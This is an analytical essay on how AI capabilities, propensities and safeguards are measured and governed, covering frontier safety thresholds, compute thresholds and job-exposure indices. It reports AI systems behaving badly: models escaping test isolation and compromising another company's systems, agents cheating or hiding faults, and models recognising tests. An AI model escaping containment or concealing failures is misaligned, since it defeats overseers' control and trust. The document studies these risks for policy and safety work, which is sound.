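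The two measures also differ in form. METR measures how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 50%, so any model with some success on short tasks gets a respectable-looking number. The index measures how often a model succeeds on a fixed set of projects, some of them far beyond its ability. The top score on the index doubled about every 3.2 months between October 2025 and November 2026, slightly faster than METR's horizon, but that can't continue because one more doubling would bring it to 83% and the next would pass 100%. The index must eventually slow down, and that won't be a sign that AI progress has slowed.

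Neither measure shows how an agent behaves when it fails. An agent that sends back a poor design and says so gets the same mark as one that hides the fault, although the client loses a day in the first case and may lose much more in the second.

### Ability, permission and propensity

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment they were supposed to stay in. This shows that they could leave, at least under that setup, but by itself it doesn't show what else they could have done, what a better-prepared attempt could achieve, or how often such models would leave if they had the chance.

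Evaluators would test whether a system can escape by telling it to try, giving it good tools and plenty of attempts, and running the test somewhere an escape can do no harm. A test that never tells the system to escape could easily miss the capability.

To find out what an agent is permitted to do, evaluators have to inspect the system it runs in, because the written rules and the technical controls can allow different things. For example, a company may forbid an agent to use the internet but overlook an open connection. Evaluators can list every password, account and network route the agent has, try them all, and compare the results with the written rules. This work has little to do with AI, and a model's benchmark scores don't help with it.

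Evaluators can measure a system's propensity to leave its test environment by giving it a way out and an ordinary task that doesn't require leaving. They count how often it leaves, then make the task harder or impossible to finish inside the environment and count again. If the system leaves only when it is stuck, the cause may be excessive persistence, and clearer instructions might be enough to fix it. If it leaves when it has no need to, evaluators would have to look for another cause.

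Detecting rare behaviour takes many trials. If a system does not escape its test environment in any of 300 independent runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that it escapes in fewer than about 1% of such runs. A company that runs it 100,000 times could still see hundreds of escapes. The same result from a weak model is even less reassuring, because the model may be inclined to escape but unable to. Its successor may have the same tendency and more skill, so evaluators need to measure propensity again each time capability rises.

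Time horizons don't measure how prone an agent is to cheat. METR looks for runs in which the agent cheated and changes their scores where necessary. This is right for a measure of capability, but it removes from the score the behaviour that a measure of propensity would count.

### What longer work does to human approval

Many safeguards assume that a person approves an agent's important actions before they take effect. That is manageable when the agent drafts one email. If it takes 1,500 actions in a run and each approval takes 20 seconds, the approver needs more than eight hours and may save no time by using the agent. In practice people will approve actions in groups or without reading them.

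An approval also does little good unless the person giving it understands what they are approving. Someone who has followed the work from the start can spot an odd decision at once, but someone who returns after a day has to reconstruct the reasons for it. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, a 27-hour task needs 2.7 hours of checking, and a 270-hour task needs 27 hours, which is most of a working week.

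The usual answer is to have the agent ask a person only about critical decisions, which is level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of autonomy, but this leaves the agent to decide which decisions are critical. The person can't review decisions the agent doesn't raise, so the safeguard depends on the agent's judgement and propensity. People may also be unsure of their own role. *Defining AI Agents* cites a study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over, and others hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do in response.

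Instructions go out of date. An agent told on Monday to book the cheapest flight may find by Thursday that the cheapest one has a ten-hour stop, which its owner would have refused. The longer the agent works alone, the more it relies on guesses about what its owner would want now. Mistakes also have more time to spread before anybody notices. If the agent misreads a date on the first day, a week of bookings may depend on that date, and some will be impossible to cancel.

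Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that more autonomy means less frequent or weaker oversight, and they think highly autonomous agents may need continuous monitoring and a way to override them. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are contained, its aims are reliably in line with people's, and its capabilities are significantly limited.

Limits on what an agent can do are more reliable than approvals, because they don't depend on anyone's attention. If the owner caps an assistant's spending at $100 a day, it can spend at most $700 in a week without supervision, however badly it has misunderstood the instructions. The spending cap doesn't stop the assistant from sending an email it shouldn't.

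## Choosing capabilities by the harm they make possible

AI companies and some governments choose what to measure by starting with a disaster they want to prevent and asking what an AI system would have to be able to do to cause it. They then name that ability in advance as a capability threshold. The owner who caps an assistant's spending reasons in much the same way, starting with a ruinous bill and working back to what the assistant would need to cause it.

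### From a described harm to a required action

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how large AI developers start with a harm, identify a capability that could make it possible, and then choose a threshold, a test and an action. Experts first write a threat scenario, a description of how the harm could happen. They then look for bottlenecks, the steps at which most attackers would fail. If an AI system could get attackers past such a step, the company names that ability in its safety policy and tests new models for it.

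The test that takes the least work compares a new model with an older one that the company already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, the company can usually stop testing. Otherwise, it tests directly for the bottleneck ability. If no bottleneck seems to remain, it can simulate much of the scenario with harmless substitutes, both with and without the model, which amounts to an uplift trial of the whole sequence.

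OpenAI's model Astra provides a cybersecurity example. The hospitals are an invented scenario, but the threshold and the dates are real.

1. **Harm.** Criminals shut down the computers of many hospitals at once, and patients go untreated.
2. **Capability.** Well-run hospitals repair the security flaws they know about, so the criminals need flaws that nobody has reported and a way to use them. Few people can do this work, and it takes them time for each target. An AI system that did it alone would remove the bottleneck.
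3. **Threshold.** OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to use them, with nobody directing it step by step.
4. **Test.** An evaluator could build closed copies of well-defended networks and count how many the model breaks into without hints. OpenAI announced preliminary evidence about Astra on 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. After more evaluations, it concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.
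5. **Action.** At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards while the model is still in development, and not only before release. OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20% to its computing costs according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and prepared stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

Reaching the highest threshold therefore didn't keep the model off the market. It changed the conditions under which OpenAI could develop and sell it.

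The Critical level is also a qualitative milestone by definition. In the framework's wording, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), High capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones risk "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". In the hospital example, we can no longer assume that expert attackers are too scarce to go after everyone at once.

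### Which capabilities the policies and laws name

METR compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, most often for threats from biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these company policies as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

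The table separates fields of harm from broader abilities and behaviour. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still current on 2 December. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries follow METR's comparison.

| Document | Fields of harm | Broader abilities and behaviour | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | chemical and biological weapons, with separate thresholds for known and novel ones | automated research, above all on AI; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | safeguards that Anthropic plans for itself, and stricter ones that it recommends to the industry |
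| OpenAI, version 2 | biology and chemistry; cybersecurity | AI self-improvement | safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | machine-learning research; misalignment | measures to reduce the risk |
| EU Code of Practice | the same three fields as Google DeepMind | loss of control, plus a list that includes learning, planning and autonomy | the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, and reduces it if not |
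| California's SB 53 | the same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight | escape from the control of the developer or user | the company must publish its own framework and comply with it |
| US federal process | cyberattacks | none | up to 30 days of voluntary government access |

("Misaligned" means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.)

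Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks. METR had listed cyber operations among the threats that an earlier version of the policy covered. Anthropic may still have safeguards against cyberattacks, but outsiders can't learn from the policy what level of hacking ability should change the company's behaviour.

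The EU Code is the most useful source on general faculties. Its first appendix lists capabilities that can contribute to a systemic risk. Some are specific to a field, such as offensive cyber capabilities, while others could serve almost any purpose, such as learning new tasks adaptively, planning over long periods, operating autonomously, and using tools. The company policies rarely treat these general capabilities as thresholds in their own right. The closest is Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, which combines a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge with heavy reliance on the system and access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross that threshold without changing the model, by giving it more access to sensitive assets.

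A threshold defined by a field, such as biology, makes it clear which safeguards to use. If a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, the company can block certain biology questions and check who is asking. The company cannot block planning in the same way, because the model needs the same skill for harmless tasks such as arranging a wedding. But a gain in a general faculty can make a model more dangerous in several fields at once, so it is more useful as a reason to retest the model than as a trigger for a particular safeguard. If a model starts learning after release, for example, the sensible response is probably to repeat the biology and hacking tests after a period of practice.

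Automated AI research falls between the two. It harms nobody directly, but Anthropic argues that it could speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly.

### The case for thresholds

The argument for naming thresholds in advance has four premises:

1. The harm needs the capability.
2. People can specify the capability before any system has it.
3. A test will detect it in time.
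4. The people responsible will then act.

If all four hold, a threshold prevents harm at a lower cost than restricting every model. Each premise has had a hard year.

An attacker may need nothing as impressive as the ability named in the policy. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and 1% succeed, which gives 10 successful attacks. A mediocre AI system raises the success rate to 2% but makes attempts so cheap that there are 10,000 of them. The criminals now succeed 200 times. A test of skill would show that the success rate had doubled and miss most of the twentyfold rise in harm. Nor is there a settled method for getting from one to the other. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still list frameworks that connect AI capabilities to their effects on cybersecurity and society among the work that remains to be done. (Some of the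 researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments of AI.)

Defenders can reply that a capability need not be necessary for the harm, as long as it makes the harm much more likely. Simulating an attack also doesn't require assuming any particular bottleneck, so it can reveal routes that the experts overlooked, and it can measure cost as well as skill. That reply seems good enough for harms that people can simulate, but nobody can currently simulate a whole society under attack.

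How much a model helps an attacker also depends on what else the attacker can use. Companies compare models against a baseline from the past so that a series of small gains can't go unnoticed. OpenAI's High threshold for biology measures a model's help against the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind's measures it against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons measures it against the best AI models of 2023.

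Capabilities are hard to specify in advance. Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic chose the former. It revised the threshold again in July to settle a further case. Suppose that better algorithms and more computing power would make AI three times as good in a year without AI's help, and nine times as good with it. AI has then compressed two years of unaided progress into one. But if AI was already improving ninefold a year before it contributed much to the research, progress hasn't visibly accelerated, and the threshold isn't met under the July wording.

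Choosing capabilities by the harm they make possible has led to a threshold in the wrong place. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had described, didn't justify those safeguards, and made reaching the threshold a reason for more testing instead.

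Still, the threshold for known biological weapons has hardly changed. The 2025 version covered models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons, and the 2026 version keeps those words. Perhaps people can specify a capability well when the harm is familiar, because they know what a biological attack involves and where beginners fail. They have no similar experience of AI that speeds up its own development. If so, the premise holds for many fields of harm but is doubtful for general abilities, which is a problem for policies based on the most ambitious milestones.

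Tests can also come too late or stop working. By July 2026, many hacking benchmarks had become too easy for AI models, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its agents had beaten every public benchmark within four weeks, and that testers were still far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin has a commercial interest because it sells that kind of testing, but it is easy to check whether models have beaten the public benchmarks. Testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models under evaluation for hacking broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

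Anthropic originally guarded against late detection with a safety margin. Its tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below the threshold even with six times as much effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing. If effective computation grows ninefold a year, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If progress doubles in speed, to 81-fold a year, the margin lasts about five months. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because nobody could predict capabilities well enough to say how large it should be. It also disclosed then that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

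The best reply is that a company can act as soon as it can no longer rule a capability out, so a test doesn't have to find the exact moment of crossing. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research then in force, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the threshold did not yet require one. With Astra, too, OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards on preliminary evidence, two weeks before it was sure. The drawback of such caution is that some models will get safeguards they turn out not to need.

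### Whether action follows

The last premise depends on people keeping promises even when doing so is against their interests. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

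Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures and its own measures are worse. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. It may still pause for other reasons, but the policy doesn't oblige it to.

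Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine the report when it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that matters to the conclusion. A model is "highly capable" if it is past the threshold for AI research. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met this threshold.

Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would achieve little. But under the change, the company has to explain itself when it reaches the threshold, rather than stop. Outsiders can use the explanation but can't enforce anything with it.

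OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework. The announcement followed the Hugging Face breach, which had exposed real gaps in OpenAI's containment, but it also came just as Astra approached the framework's highest level, and a cynic would say that companies revise their rules when the rules start to constrain them. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, which would make the policy stricter. It has also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Companies do sometimes act against their own commercial interests, then, but Anthropic, at least, no longer guarantees that it will.

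Law is the obvious remedy for a collective action problem because it binds competitors too. SB 53 makes large developers comply with the frameworks they publish, but each company still chooses its own thresholds. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for SB 53, so a change to its voluntary policy doesn't automatically change its legal duties. The EU Code is more demanding about form. Its signatories must define measurable risk tiers, and at least one tier must lie above what the model can already do, which keeps a company from running out of thresholds.

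### A threshold that the public cannot read

The US federal government tests AI models for one kind of dangerous capability, cyber, and keeps the threshold secret. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed several agencies to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".

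Developers who take part can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order prohibits using this process to create a licensing requirement.

The White House said that its framework for testing AI models was ready by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). An official told reporters that the tests examine whether systems can find vulnerabilities and penetrate external networks (The Yeshiva World, *AI OVERSIGHT*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. *A secret AI review framework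 is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that large companies had read the rules, while most open-source developers had not.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It suggests that federally funded research centres, several of which already work with these agencies, assess the process while the agencies keep the final decision. This would take more time and money, but the centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings.

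There is a decent case for keeping the test questions secret, because companies could train on them and attackers might learn from them, but a much weaker one for hiding the threshold. OpenAI described its Critical level in one sentence without helping any hacker. Without a similar sentence from the government, nobody outside it can tell whether a "covered frontier model" is more or less dangerous than a Critical one, or whether the government has changed the threshold.

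### Counting computation instead

Lawmakers also have to decide which developers a law covers, and they mostly do this by the amount of computation used in training. Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

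For a language model, engineers estimate the computation with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, just under the European threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over, but the extra two trillion tokens are unlikely to make the model dangerous.

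The measure is attractive because a developer knows it before training starts. It also doesn't depend on prompting, a model can't underperform on it, and two people calculating it separately should get roughly the same number. A capability test has none of these advantages.

But computation is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between them changes over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as in an illustration in Anthropic's policy, a developer could match the capability of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations about two years later using only 10²⁵. Models as capable as those a fixed threshold was meant to cover would then fall below it. The training total also excludes the computation used to run a model, which can raise its scores considerably. A specialised tool for designing biological molecules may need far less training than a chatbot and still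 pose a greater biological risk.

Raising or lowering a training compute threshold doesn't make it a reliable measure of capability in a given field, because that capability also depends on the training data and methods. The threshold works better for deciding which developers have to test their models than as a substitute for the tests. The AI Act more or less treats it that way. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

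OpenAI has proposed another stand-in, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it had to pick among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests to decide when developers must show that their safeguards work. Perplexity reflects what training achieved and not only the resources used, so it captures gains from better algorithms. However, it varies with the test text, and two models with equal perplexity could differ greatly in their knowledge of viruses. The proposal does not specify the thresholds.

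### Measuring propensities and safeguards as well

A capability is only one of the things that determine how much harm occurs. For harm that a system causes without anyone asking for it, a rough sum is

expected incidents = runs × propensity × capability × (1 − share that safeguards stop)

Suppose a company runs an agent 100,000 times, the agent attempts something harmful in one run out of 10,000, half of its attempts would succeed, and the safeguards stop 90% of those. The company should expect half an incident. If the agent becomes so skilled that every attempt would succeed, the figure doubles to one. If the safeguards fail completely and its skill stays the same, the figure rises tenfold to five. An evaluator who measured only capability would have missed the more important change. (The factors aren't really independent, since a more skilled agent may also be better at getting around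 safeguards.)

Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people can use a system for a cyberattack depends on which safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. The EU Code lets companies add propensities to risk tiers that they define by capability. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives separate arguments that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment the company knows of is unlikely to do much harm, and that its safeguards would probably catch much of what remains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* takes a similar approach from training to release, with checks on alignment, containment, blocking and monitoring.

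But each added factor is harder to measure than the first. Rare behaviour takes thousands of runs to detect, and the Risk Report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Tests of safeguards cover only the attacks that testers thought to try. A company also has an interest in concluding that its own safeguards are sufficient.

Evidence that a model lacks a capability is more robust than evidence about its behaviour or safeguards, because it holds regardless of the model's tendencies and even if someone steals a copy, at least until someone improves the model. For a model that anyone can download, it is nearly the only evidence available, since users can remove the safeguards. But this evidence becomes unavailable as models gain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic expects its own safety arguments to rely on limited capability at first, and later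 on restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how the model tends to behave. That order seems right. A capability threshold can determine when a company has to produce the fuller safety argument, and measurements of behaviour and safeguards can then determine whether that argument is good enough to go ahead.

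## Choosing capabilities by their effect on work and by what they show about the future

A ministry of labour or education needs to know which jobs AI could change, so it can start from the tasks people do at work and identify the abilities AI would need to do the same tasks. It has little use for a threshold on hacking. A government that has to plan for 2030 without knowing how fast AI will advance should instead look for observations that would show which future is coming.

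### From nine scales to 900 occupations

In 2026 the OECD published a measure of how exposed occupations are to AI. It is based on the AI Capability Gap, the difference between what each of roughly 900 occupations requires on the nine capability scales and what AI can do on them. A smaller gap means higher potential exposure.

The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* sets out a method for such a comparison. People who know an occupation judge which level it needs on each scale. Statistical methods and AI then extend these judgements to the tens of thousands of tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations, and its European counterpart. A simple way to write the resulting gap is

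gap = sum over the scales of max(0, level the job requires − level AI has reached)

so that a surplus on one scale can't make up for a shortfall on another.

The OECD uses teaching as an example. It tentatively judges that, to adapt lessons and materials to different pupils, a teacher needs level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. Its November 2024 ratings put AI at about level 3 in language and level 2 in the other two. AI therefore fell short by about 2 levels in language, 3 in social interaction and 2 in problem solving, or 7 in total. If AI has since reached level 4 in both language and problem solving, the total falls to 4, of which social interaction accounts for 3. An education ministry would then learn most from a good test of social interaction, one of the abilities that lack formal tests, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework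 to measure AI capabilities*.

InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) gives the results for groups of occupations. Office and administrative support has the smallest gap, at 0.8, and billing clerks, file clerks and data entry workers score at or near zero. Production follows at 2.0, food preparation and serving at 2.5, and sales at 2.6. Law and education both score 5.8, and community and social service scores 6.4. (The figure for education covers all nine scales and is still below the 7 for three scales above, perhaps because adapting lessons is harder than much of what the group does.)

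If AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread to computing and mathematical jobs, finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. That may have happened already, given how old the ratings are.

The totals also treat every step on every scale as equal, which can mislead. Suppose AI falls short of a cook's job only in manipulation, by two levels, and short of an analyst's job by one level in each of two abilities. Both jobs have a gap of 2, but the cook's may be much safer from automation, since a machine that can't handle a knife is of little use in a kitchen even if it understands recipes well.

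### A few abilities or thousands of tasks

Labour economists moved from studying whole occupations to studying tasks because a new technology affects the parts of a job differently. The OECD accepts this but objects that a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, too many for officials to follow. Most tasks also draw on several abilities, and AI may be good at some and poor at others. A short list of human abilities is easier to explain than a long list of tasks.

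The *Global Automation Atlas* instead classifies tasks, covering 18,797 of them in 124 country settings, or about 2.3 million combinations. No panel of experts could judge that many, so language models supplied the labels. This makes it easier than it used to be to measure large numbers of tasks, but results for so many tasks are still hard to explain to a minister. Separate figures for each country are useful because a task that is worth automating where wages are high may not be worth automating where they are low.

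Broad abilities can also mislead about what machines can do, as GPT-5's uneven profile showed. A small gap is a reason to test AI on an occupation's actual tasks before concluding that it can do them.

The choice of method can even reverse the result. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) uses a task-based index and finds that 94% of British jobs had some exposure to language models by 2023/24, but only 13% had high exposure. The most exposed were skilled scientific and technical professions, not clerks. The International Labour Organization warns in *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) that such indices vary widely with the method.

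The two results probably measure different things. The British index counts tasks that AI could make more efficient, and a chemist has many of those. The OECD's gap is small only if AI has nearly all the abilities a job requires, and a chemist needs some that AI lacks. If that is right, the OECD's measure is better for identifying jobs AI could take over, and the British index is better for identifying where it could help people work faster.

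### Exposure and adoption

Neither index shows what employers will do. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the OECD doesn't offer its measure as a prediction of automation or job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation, how firms organise work and what society wants. The OECD's 2025 method includes discussions with people in each occupation, and the first question is whether society ever wants AI to do the task.

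Even where employers do adopt AI, demand can rise enough to protect jobs. InvestmentNews reports the view of Jeffrey Roach, chief economist at LPL Financial, that lower costs may create more work than they remove. His example is diagnostic imaging centres, which many people expected to shed staff but which were hiring in April 2026 as cheaper scans brought in more patients. Demand for bookkeeping had fallen. The arithmetic is

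staff hours = number of scans × staff hours per scan

If AI halves the hours per scan, employment falls by half when the number of scans stays the same and rises by 10% when the number of scans grows by 120%. An exposure index helps estimate the hours per scan, but not how many scans people will want.

One month's payroll figures from an investment firm's economist can't establish the long-run effect, but they show why a ministry shouldn't treat a gap of zero as a forecast of unemployment. The ministry can use the gap to decide which occupations to watch, and then it needs figures on hiring, wages and AI use in those occupations.

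### Observations that tell futures apart

Planners who don't know how fast AI will advance often write scenarios, descriptions of several futures that could plausibly happen. A measurement helps them only if its result is more likely in one future than in another. In the usual rule for updating odds,

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation in future A / chance of it in future B)

Suppose a department gives even odds to a fast future and a slow one. If AI would probably write nearly all software by 2030 in either future, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and seeing this happen would barely change the department's odds. By contrast, suppose there is an 80% chance in the fast future, and a 20% chance in the slow one, that a system which keeps the skills it learns after release will appear by 2028. Seeing such a system by then would move the odds from 1:1 to 4:1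 in favor of the fast future.

The OECD has four trajectories to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the UK published on 15 June, has no stall. Even its lowest score for capability describes systems well beyond those of mid-2026. It combines three rates of progress with five other uncertainties (who controls the best systems, security, adoption, job losses and cooperation between countries) to make five scenarios:

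| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | *Slow Burn*: limited use, most harms contained. *Open Frontier*: wider use, freely available models nearly as good as the best, many harms not contained |
| Continues | matches most people at most cognitive tasks | *Augmented Growth*: people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs. *Transformation Economy*: AI replaces many office workers, and most profits go abroad |
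| Takes off | outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | *Take-Off*: an arms race, with systems that conceal their own goals |

An annex summarises the capability trajectories so that departments can write more detailed versions for their own fields. The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government, because departments are meant to test policies against them. They also don't include probabilities, so departments have to estimate their own.

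Learning, reasoning and agency all help to distinguish the slowest future from the fastest. In the next table, the middle columns follow the two ends of the Government Office for Science's capability scale, and the last column restates evidence from late 2026.

| | Low end for 2030 | High end for 2030 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | no continuous learning after release | learns from its mistakes | clear gains from practice at one board game |
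| Reasoning | supports discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs alone | produces breakthrough insights | proofs of famous open problems |
| Agency | struggles with long, open-ended tasks | coordinates with people and other AI systems | 27-hour time horizon on checkable tasks, weaker office work |

AI already seems to have passed the low end for reasoning. Four months after the UK published the scenarios, a Claude model independently found the core of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is hard to describe as only supporting a discovery. Slow Burn also describes AI in 2030 as "limited at producing novel insights", which is doubtful after the autumn's proofs.

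Someone who still expects a slow future can reply that Slow Burn allows AI to outperform experts wherever answers can be checked, and mathematics is the clearest case. This is a fair defence, but it means that AI breakthroughs in general no longer distinguish the futures very well, though breakthroughs in work that nobody can check quickly might. Slow Burn's other limits, on strategy, negotiation and judgements about values, have held up better, and models' weak results at choosing between research proposals are consistent with those limits.

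Slow Burn places AI above the bottom of its own scale for learning. It says that AI has a basic ability to adapt in use but will struggle to retain what it learns. The board game results don't show whether gains last, so a retention test would give the department more evidence about which future is coming than another test of how fast a system improves.

The capabilities in the middle trajectory may arrive early. AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030 in Augmented Growth and from 2029 in Transformation Economy. The best system's 41% on the Remote Labor Index suggests this could happen sooner, but the weaker results on Epoch AI's own office work suggest that 2029 could still be about right for work that depends on knowing the organisation.

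### Indicators tied to disputed questions

Another way to choose observations is to find out what experts disagree about. For the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, trace most disputes about the arrival of human-level AI to a few questions and attach something to monitor to each. (Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

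| What to monitor | Question it bears on | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tests that resist memorisation | Are current methods enough for general intelligence? | expert level on some tests, well below it on newer ones |
| Share of AI research that AI does | Will AI sharply speed up its own development? | large help with programming, people still direct the research |
| Productivity and depth of use | How soon will new capabilities change the economy? | gains for some workers, none visible in national statistics |
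| Cost of training and the gains it brings | Will larger training runs bring smaller returns? | $100 million to $1 billion for the largest runs |
| Tasks that matter for national security | Can models act on their knowledge? | broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations |

Several of these entries were out of date within the year. In September OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, a level that by definition involves complex operations. In November Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The entry on reasoning was already questionable when RAND published it, because one of its examples of a test far beyond current models was ARC-AGI-2, and the same publication reports that a Google model scored about 85% on that test.

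But an indicator can change a lot without answering the question it was chosen to answer. The autumn's proofs are evidence that current methods can reason about new problems, yet some sceptics instead doubt that these methods can invent the better designs they think general intelligence needs. Sarma and colleagues also point out that, if new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could do a growing share of AI research merely to keep progress at its present pace. The share of research done by AI therefore has to be interpreted alongside the speed of progress.

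RAND's table has no row for learning after release, although the UK scenarios use it to distinguish between scenarios. This omission is serious for a government because a system that learns in use would make the tests behind several other rows less reliable.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of results that should make planners revise any assumption of slow progress: AI doing more than half of AI research, and a system completing software projects of several weeks on its own. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a 40-hour working week in January 2027 and two working weeks around May. The metric covers only tidy, checkable tasks, so planners should also look at real projects. Even so, a department whose 2030 plans assume slow progress may have to revise them within months.

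### Why no single milestone changed policy

By early 2026 AI had passed professional examinations, saturated benchmarks that researchers had expected to last for years, and won users faster than almost any earlier product. Yet, Sarma and colleagues observe, "Policy did not change dramatically in response to any single capability milestone." They argue that this is because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people disagree about what a result means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They therefore advise against using indicators to trigger responses automatically, and value them mainly for keeping an assessment up to date.

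The observation doesn't show that milestones are useless for policy. Nobody had said beforehand what a government should do when a chatbot passed a bar exam, and it isn't obvious that the government should have done anything. The observation is also only about single milestones. Many together may have changed what officials believe, and policy with it, without any one being decisive. RAND doesn't compare policies before and after particular results, so it can't tell these possibilities apart.

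A milestone did matter where somebody had written down its consequences in advance. OpenAI had done so for the Critical level, and it strengthened its safeguards when Astra reached that level. This is one company following its own rules, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause shows that companies can abandon such rules. Still, the example suggests that officials should choose the decision first and the milestone afterwards. If they can't name anything they would do differently because of a measurement, they probably don't need it.

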